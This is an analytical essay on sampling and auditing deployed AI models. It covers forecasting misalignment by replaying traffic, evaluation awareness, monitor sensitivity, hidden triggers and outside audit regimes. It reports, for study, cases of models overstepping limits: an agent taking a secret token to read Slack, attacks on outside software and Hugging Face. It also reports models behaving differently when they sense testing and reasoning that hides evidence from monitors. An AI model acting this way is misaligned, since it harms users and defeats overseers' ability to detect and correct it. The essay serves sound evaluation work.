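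For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 70,000 times a day.

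### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs after release. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This simulation uses the right requests, so any gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the test environment. Comparing it with the original simulation, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the change in requests.

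The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed.

Developers can work around a faulty environment by simulating both the new model and its predecessor. If the fault affects both about equally, it largely cancels out when they compare the two rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, and forecasts about as much disallowed content as from GPT-5.5. It also reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 had a median error, measured against that model's real traffic, of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

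But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much by then that it could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. In April, it forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so most of the drop seems to come from the change in measurement. A developer who improves the method between forecast and release needs to keep running the old version as well to find out whether the forecast was right.

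These errors can make an upper bound too low. Suppose the developer of the invented system replays all 10,000 of last month's dangerous requests with a new model and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures a month, but this accounts only for chance in the model's answers. If the simulation were as wrong as it was about calculator hacking, the upper bound would be about 60 a month.

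Replaying that whole slice would still be far better than replaying a random sample of all traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If the invented model fails on 0.1% of dangerous requests, it fails once in 10 million interactions, which is far below this limit. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as with samples of real traffic.

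### Tests that look like tests

Developers also want simulations because models can often recognise ordinary tests. Consider a hypothetical model that fails 1% of the time when it treats a situation as real and 0.1% when it treats it as a test. If it recognises 99% of test questions as tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will fail about 0.11% of the time in testing and about 0.96% in use, almost nine times as often.

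Williams and colleagues measured this *evaluation awareness* in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. They also had AI monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

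| Share of transcripts | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

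A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that they barely agreed, so a low score on one is weak evidence of a low score on the others. The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open-weight models, in which doing so had little effect on their answers. It also cites evidence that knowledge of tests picked up in training may make a model behave more safely without any mention of a test in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the effect.

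*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that evaluators don't need to determine what a model is aware of. It defines the *evaluation differential* as the gap between a model's behaviour on a task it recognises as a test and its behaviour on the same task under deployment-like conditions. If the gap is large, a safety claim based on the test needs to be narrower, whatever the cause. This seems right for sampling, because the calculation uses only the difference in failure rates.

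Tests before release can also overstate misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. The less realistic tests may have caused some of the sabotage they measured.

Some suspicion is harmless for forecasting. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If users set tasks that look like tests, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment, and the test still represents deployment. An evaluator should match the rate of suspicion in real traffic, which is not zero. At least one other developer has made this comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned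 being tested about as often in safety tests as in deployment, except in jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak.

### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services it used last month have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk causing the damage the test is supposed to predict.

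Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the agent's tools by reading each command and writing a plausible result. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

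To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use.

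In later versions with GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time when the sessions were its own and 42.6% of the time when they were GPT-6 Astra's. A stronger discriminator might explain some of the decline.

OpenAI has partly checked one of these agent forecasts. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and when it monitored the model's use inside the company, it saw increases similar in size to those it had forecast. Part of the replayed traffic came from an almost finished version of Sol, which made the forecast easier.

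OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misalignment (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the reduction from Sol to Astra is between about 30% and 70%. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

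That calculation assumes that the monitor catches the same share of each model's severe failures. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe failures but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have had the same true rate. Nothing suggests that the difference is that big, but an evaluator would need to measure the monitor's sensitivity for each model before concluding that severe failures had halved.

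Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models generated the original traffic, so that last figure isn't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is reassuring about the test awareness Astra expressed, but it can't rule out an effect from awareness it didn't express.

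### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to real conversations they can replay. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each new model and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

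Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough picture of a model's behaviour, but its forecasts are too inaccurate to decide whether one model is safer than another.

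Some errors were much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. The exact figure probably depends on how they averaged, because the mean error over all eight misalignment categories, including those six, was only a factor of 3.6. It is unsurprising that forecasts were weaker for the agent categories, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

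Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0. But it roughly tripled the average error for concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to compare what the model told the user with what it concluded in its reasoning.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is true, an evaluator who assumes the first would treat mild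 chats as evidence about how models respond to dangerous requests.

### What past traffic cannot contain

Changes in traffic caused only a small error in the GPT-5.4 forecast, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, used in similar ways a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

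A more capable model attracts new uses. If the invented system's next model were good enough to run databases unsupervised, customers might double the number of coding-agent runs from 990,000 to 1.98 million. With an unchanged failure rate of 0.5%, harm from that slice would also double, from 990,000 to 1.98 million units. Forecasting the failure rate perfectly would not reveal this increase, because total risk also depends on the number of runs. Many of the new runs would also involve tasks that nobody gave the old model, so the failure rate itself would be a guess.

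New tools cause the same difficulty. If the developer will connect a payment service next month, no old conversation contains a request to use it. Testers have to write such requests themselves, so the sample reflects their guesses about what users will ask.

Users also adapt to a new model as they learn what it is good at, trust it with more, and share tricks that work. Attackers do this deliberately, so last month's jailbreaks, which targeted the old model's weaknesses, may be poor predictors of next month's. Simulating a single reply also can't show how a conversation with the new model would develop, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might for long agent sessions or for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence.

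#### Triggers

Replaying old conversations can't expose a hidden trigger, such as a secret phrase, if the trigger never occurs in them. This is another reason for deliberate searches. Someone may have planted the trigger, or it may have arisen by accident in training. If it depends on an event after the release, no earlier sample of traffic can contain it.

#### Behaviour that depends on being observed

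The same reasoning applies to a model that behaves well only when it appears to be observed. Realistic simulation helps here because a model can respond only to its input. If simulated inputs were exactly like real ones, the model would have to behave the same way in both cases, whatever its dispositions.

A very small difference between situations before and after release may be enough to change a model's behaviour. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is certain that a situation is real, which might happen in one interaction in 10,000. A discriminator that is right about half the time on average could easily miss those cases. Its failure also shows only that one model, given one set of instructions, found no difference, and the model under test may be better at finding one.

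Signs of evaluation awareness are increasing, which makes it harder to predict behaviour after release from samples taken before it. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo Research's test runs, according to OpenAI. Apollo concluded that, given this and its short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's later system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

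It is also unsafe to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought it was in a test. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, often while considering that the environment might be fake. Real users would have less to fear if Astra attacked only when the environment was in fact fake. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that acts carelessly in tests will therefore sometimes do so in real use, if it sometimes mistakes real use for a test.

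Samples of real traffic avoid much of this problem. The evaluator draws them after the interactions, so the model can't have had information about which ones someone would review. It may still have information that the developer monitors its traffic in general, and behave differently where the context suggests no monitoring, as on a customer's own servers.

### Sampling again after release

Behaviour also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the weekly rate varied more within a release than between neighbouring releases. The difference between releases was larger only for the most changeable categories, roughly the top quarter.

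They point out that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so users' habits were not the only cause. Whatever the cause, a good estimate from a model's first week can be out of date by its eighth, even though the model has the same name and weights. The result also suggests basing forecasts on the latest traffic instead of an average over several months, as the researchers had done.

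An evaluator can detect such changes by drawing a new random sample every week, judging it with the same instructions each time, and setting an alarm for an unusual number of failures. The next table divides the invented system's monthly exposure-weighted reviews into four weekly samples.

| Slice (invented example) | Reviews a week | Usual failure rate | Alarm at | False alarms | Weekly chance of noticing a doubling | Weekly chance of noticing a tenfold rise |
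|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents with tool access | 870 | 0.5% | 10 failures | About one in 72 weeks | 38% | Almost 100% |
| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 440 | 0.1% | 3 failures | About one in 97 weeks | 6% | 81% |

A doubling among coding agents would have about an 85% chance of setting off the alarm within four weeks. Among dangerous requests, a doubling could go unnoticed for many months. Weekly samples are good at catching a sudden collapse in safety, such as a jailbreak that spreads overnight, but poor at catching a slow decline when failures are rare. Combining several weeks of samples helps detect slow declines but delays the warning.

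When an alarm signals a rise in failures, the evaluator can help find the cause by running a stored sample of earlier conversations through the current system. If the old requests now produce more failures than they did originally, something in the system has changed, perhaps a system prompt or a filter. If they don't, the new failures probably come from what users are now asking. The judge also needs checking, because an update to its underlying AI model could by itself raise the number of flags. The evaluator can do this by running the judge again on the stored replies and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones.

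## What can be concluded about the whole system?

Suppose the evaluator of the invented system draws 10,000 exposure-weighted reviews from March's traffic and finds no failures, which gives the upper bound of 170,000 units of harm. Customers and regulators have broader questions, such as whether the system is safe enough to keep running. Answering them from the bound requires an argument with several premises, and a premise can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

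### From the sample to the system

The table shows what happens to the invented result when one premise fails and the others hold.

| Premise | If it fails (invented example) | What still follows |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling frame matches the population | If the logs omit 1% of the exposure, possible harm rises from 170,000 to about 5.8 million units | The bound for logged interactions |
| Slices and severities are adequate | If a dangerous failure is ten times as bad as assumed, the bound rises to 1.7 million units | The bounds on the number of failures |
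| The sample was random within slices | There is no bound at any stated confidence | These 10,000 interactions were clean |
| Judges are accurate | If they miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 340,000 units | A bound on the failures they can recognise |
| The analysis allows for links | Claims about layered safeguards or an unusually bad month fail | The bound for March, if the evaluator drew interactions one by one |
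| Conditions persist | Nothing follows about April | Everything about March |

A claim about March doesn't need conditions to persist, and common causes barely affect it. A claim about April needs all six premises.

Clean reviews are no evidence for most of these premises, so they need other support. For example, an evaluator could check the frame by comparing the log with records of billing or computing time. If the model used enough computing time for about 110 million interactions and the log contains 100 million, some are probably missing.

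A warranted conclusion from the invented sample would be:

At 95% confidence, the model did at most 190,000 units of harm in the four listed slices of logged March interactions. That total could include 19 failures on dangerous requests. The figure uses severities fixed before the review and assumes that the judges catch at least 90% of failures in every slice.

An unwarranted one would be:

> We tested 10,000 interactions without finding a failure, so the system is 99.97% safe.

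The 99.97% is 100% minus the upper bound of 0.03% on the exposure-weighted failure rate. It is not a share of interactions, though a reader will probably take it as one. The 170,000 units of harm could be 170,000 failures in general chat, or 0.17% of the month's traffic, so the sample doesn't show that even 99.9% of interactions were acceptable. The sentence also has no date, and "the system" could include versions of the model that nobody sampled. Calling it "safe" requires a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and that decision can't come from a sample.

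### Abstraction errors

An evaluator can get every premise right for one product and still mislead people about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which someone judges the whole from one part alone. They describe four ways it can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers also run research models, preview versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose the invented developer has an internal agent that runs 50,000 times a month and has a severity of 2,000 because it can change training code. The agent would add 100 million units of exposure, and coverage of the company's total exposure would be 85%, however thoroughly the evaluator had sampled the public product.

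*Configuration drift* occurs when the audited setup differs from the one people use. The same model can behave differently with a new tool, a looser filter or another system prompt, and a developer may send some users to a different model at certain times of day. A test bench usually has one configuration, whereas a random sample of real traffic includes every configuration in proportion to its use. The sample can't include configurations introduced after it was taken.

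Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still provide the same help in pieces over several chats. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

The last error is a mismatch between security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the outputs won't appear in the developer's logs. Even a large sample of the developer's traffic therefore provides no evidence about this risk. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

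They conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. That is right for claims about a company, but a finding about one product is still useful if it is worded to cover only that product.

### Levels of assurance

Accountants have terms for how far readers can rely on a conclusion. A full financial audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. A lighter review gives *limited assurance*. The accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd patterns, then reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

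AI evaluators also often use the negative form ("we found no evidence that..."), which is equally true after ten clean reviews or 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is 26% after ten clean reviews and 0.03% after 10,000, so readers learn much more from the bound than from the sentence.

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier developers with four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

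| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | API access to versions of one system, some internal information | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, internal documents, staff interviews | Sampled areas are representative and the company isn't deceiving them |
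| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not yet consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible.

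AAL-2 rests on a large assumption. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect problems in systems or processes that the auditors didn't sample. In the invented system, a similar assumption was the only basis for concluding that unsampled dangerous requests led to at most three failures a month.

Auditors can calculate some of what they would otherwise have to assume if they have a complete list of systems and choose from it at random. Suppose a developer runs 40 systems, and the auditors thoroughly examine ten chosen at random and find no serious defect. At 95% confidence, up to nine of the other 30 could still have one. It would make more sense to always examine the few most dangerous systems and choose at random among the rest.

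### Conclusions that lapse

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because models and jailbreaks keep changing. Findings about logging and access controls should last longer, and findings about who has the authority to stop a release should last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a finding about behaviour from an annual audit could be three models old before the next audit.

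An evaluator can deal with this by listing in advance the events that end a conclusion's validity. For the invented system, the list would include new weights, a changed system prompt or filter, a new tool, and an alarm from the weekly samples. It should also include changes in traffic, because more coding-agent runs mean more harm even at the same failure rate. A condition is useful if anybody with the records can check it, such as "this conclusion lapses if coding-agent runs exceed 1.2 million a month".

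According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids a new assessment for every small update. But someone has to decide whether a new model is within the scope, and the developer has an obvious interest in finding that it is.

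A lapsed conclusion may still be true. The March sample remains good evidence about March and may be a reason to expect something similar in April, but it no longer supports a claim about the current system at 95% confidence.

### When one failure is material

In accounting, an error is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. Auditors usually start with a threshold, often about 5% of pre-tax profit, and worry less about errors that total much less. But a small error can also be material because of its nature. For example, a €10,000 bribe may change an investor's view of a large company's managers, even though it hardly affects profit.

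One severe AI failure can matter whatever the average harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Total risk adds up harm over a month, so one such incident and many minor failures can produce the same total.

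Suppose the invented developer therefore sets a separate limit of one failure a month on the 10,000 dangerous requests. To show with 95% confidence that the model met this limit, judges who make no mistakes would have to read about 7,760 of the requests and find no failures, which is so many that the developer might as well have someone read them all. The exposure-weighted sample contains only 1,761 dangerous requests.

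A severe failure is also evidence about what could happen next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. An evaluator who counted only the harm done would barely change their estimate of total risk, which would be a serious mistake.

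### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Sampling can provide evidence for only some of these claims.

Auditors disagree about how much sampling contributes to assurance. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced by random sampling because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A safety case needs both undetected sampling and a separate search for new problems.

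Consider the claim that the invented system will give no more than 20 harmful answers a month to dangerous requests between April and June. The case for it might use five kinds of evidence:

- The March sample limits how often users got harmful answers that month.
- Deliberate attack testing shows whether determined people can find methods that March's users didn't try. The testers should use ordinary-looking accounts, because Krywko reports that Transluce found models slightly more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees.
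- Study of the model's internal activity may show whether it treats tests differently from real use. This evidence is indirect, but it bears on whether results from attack tests will carry over to deployment.
- Tests of the filter, using requests on which the model has failed, show how many harmful answers would still reach users.
- Governance records show whether the filters are on everywhere and who can withdraw the model if they fail. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the missing filters were a failure of this kind, and no sample from the public product would have revealed it.

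If the claim needs all of this evidence, one weak part can undermine the whole case. For example, excellent test results for a filter give little assurance about the whole system if nobody knows where the filter is running.

#### Counting evidence once

Two pieces of evidence for the same claim can increase confidence in it, but only to the extent that they don't share weaknesses. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the invented model is seriously vulnerable to jailbreaks. A red team that would miss such a vulnerability 20% of the time finds nothing, which lowers the chance to 2.2%. Another team with the same miss rate also finds nothing.

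If the two teams' misses are independent, the chance that a vulnerability remains falls to 0.4%. If the teams used similar prompts, the second might miss 80% of the vulnerabilities that the first missed, and the chance would fall only to 1.7%. Assuming independence would then understate the remaining risk by a factor of about four. The assessor has to estimate how likely the second result was given the first, which is difficult. Assuming independence is also an estimate, and usually an optimistic one.

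An assessor can also count the same evidence twice in a safety case under different names. An assessor who used the March reviews to justify a prior belief can't then use them to update it. A favourable outside review of a developer's test is a valuable check on the test, but not another test. Reviewers can help by saying where their information came from. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

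### Should the conclusion be a number?

Verbal ratings are hard to check. When Anthropic raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or whether another company's "low" meant the same thing. People can compare a numerical bound with a limit or last year's figure, and can find out that it was wrong, as OpenAI did with its forecast for calculator hacking. Readers can also see the judgements behind a number, so anyone who thinks a severity is ten times too low can change it and recalculate.

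One argument against using numbers is that the "95%" accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. Suppose each of the six premises also has a 95% chance of being true. The chance of avoiding all seven errors is then about 70% if they are independent, and could be as low as 65% if they are not. Even these figures are generous, because nobody has measured the chance that a list of slices is complete. The errors can also be enormous, as with the unsampled dangerous slice.

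People will repeat "170,000 units" or "99.97%" without the conditions, and a developer under pressure can improve the figure by choosing convenient severities. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". He could cite a precise total built on guessed severities as a good example.

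Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that "low risk" depends on the same doubtful premises but hides them. An evaluator can publish a range for the severities and show how far the bound moves when a premise fails. Critics can answer that the data on the worst harms are too weak to give a useful number, so any reassuring number comes from the prior. That is often true, but it is a reason to publish the weak bound, which shows readers how little is known. For example, 1,761 clean reviews are still consistent with 17 failures a month.

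It seems worth putting numbers on failures in a defined slice and period, and reporting the number of reviews and the judge's accuracy with them. A single figure for the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to defend, because it would rest almost entirely on assumptions. A bound also has to be compared with an accepted limit, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much risk is acceptable among the field's open problems.

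### What outside audits now require

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and METR later proposed something similar. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that his company would adopt the approach too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for legislation on testing and auditing.

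Auditors who have access like an employee's may lose some of their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among staff was a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic also keeps the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, although it says it won't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does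 not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and describe any material deviations. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says the audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York law.

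The Illinois audit checks compliance rather than measuring risk. The Act requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but lets the developer set its own thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, including rules on sampling, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves.

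Lawmakers and companies are trying to set standards for AI oversight. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California laws that set up working groups on auditing standards and a state register of auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees US brokers.

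Commitment 8 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatory companies to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies can decide who provides this assurance and how to organise it.

None of these provisions specifies how to sample a model's behaviour or what share of the risk an audit must cover. The Illinois Act comes closest, because it requires the auditor to describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and the developer to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could use that description to report the slices, the number of reviews in each and the exposure left unsampled, but could apparently also meet the requirement by listing the documents read and the people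 interviewed.
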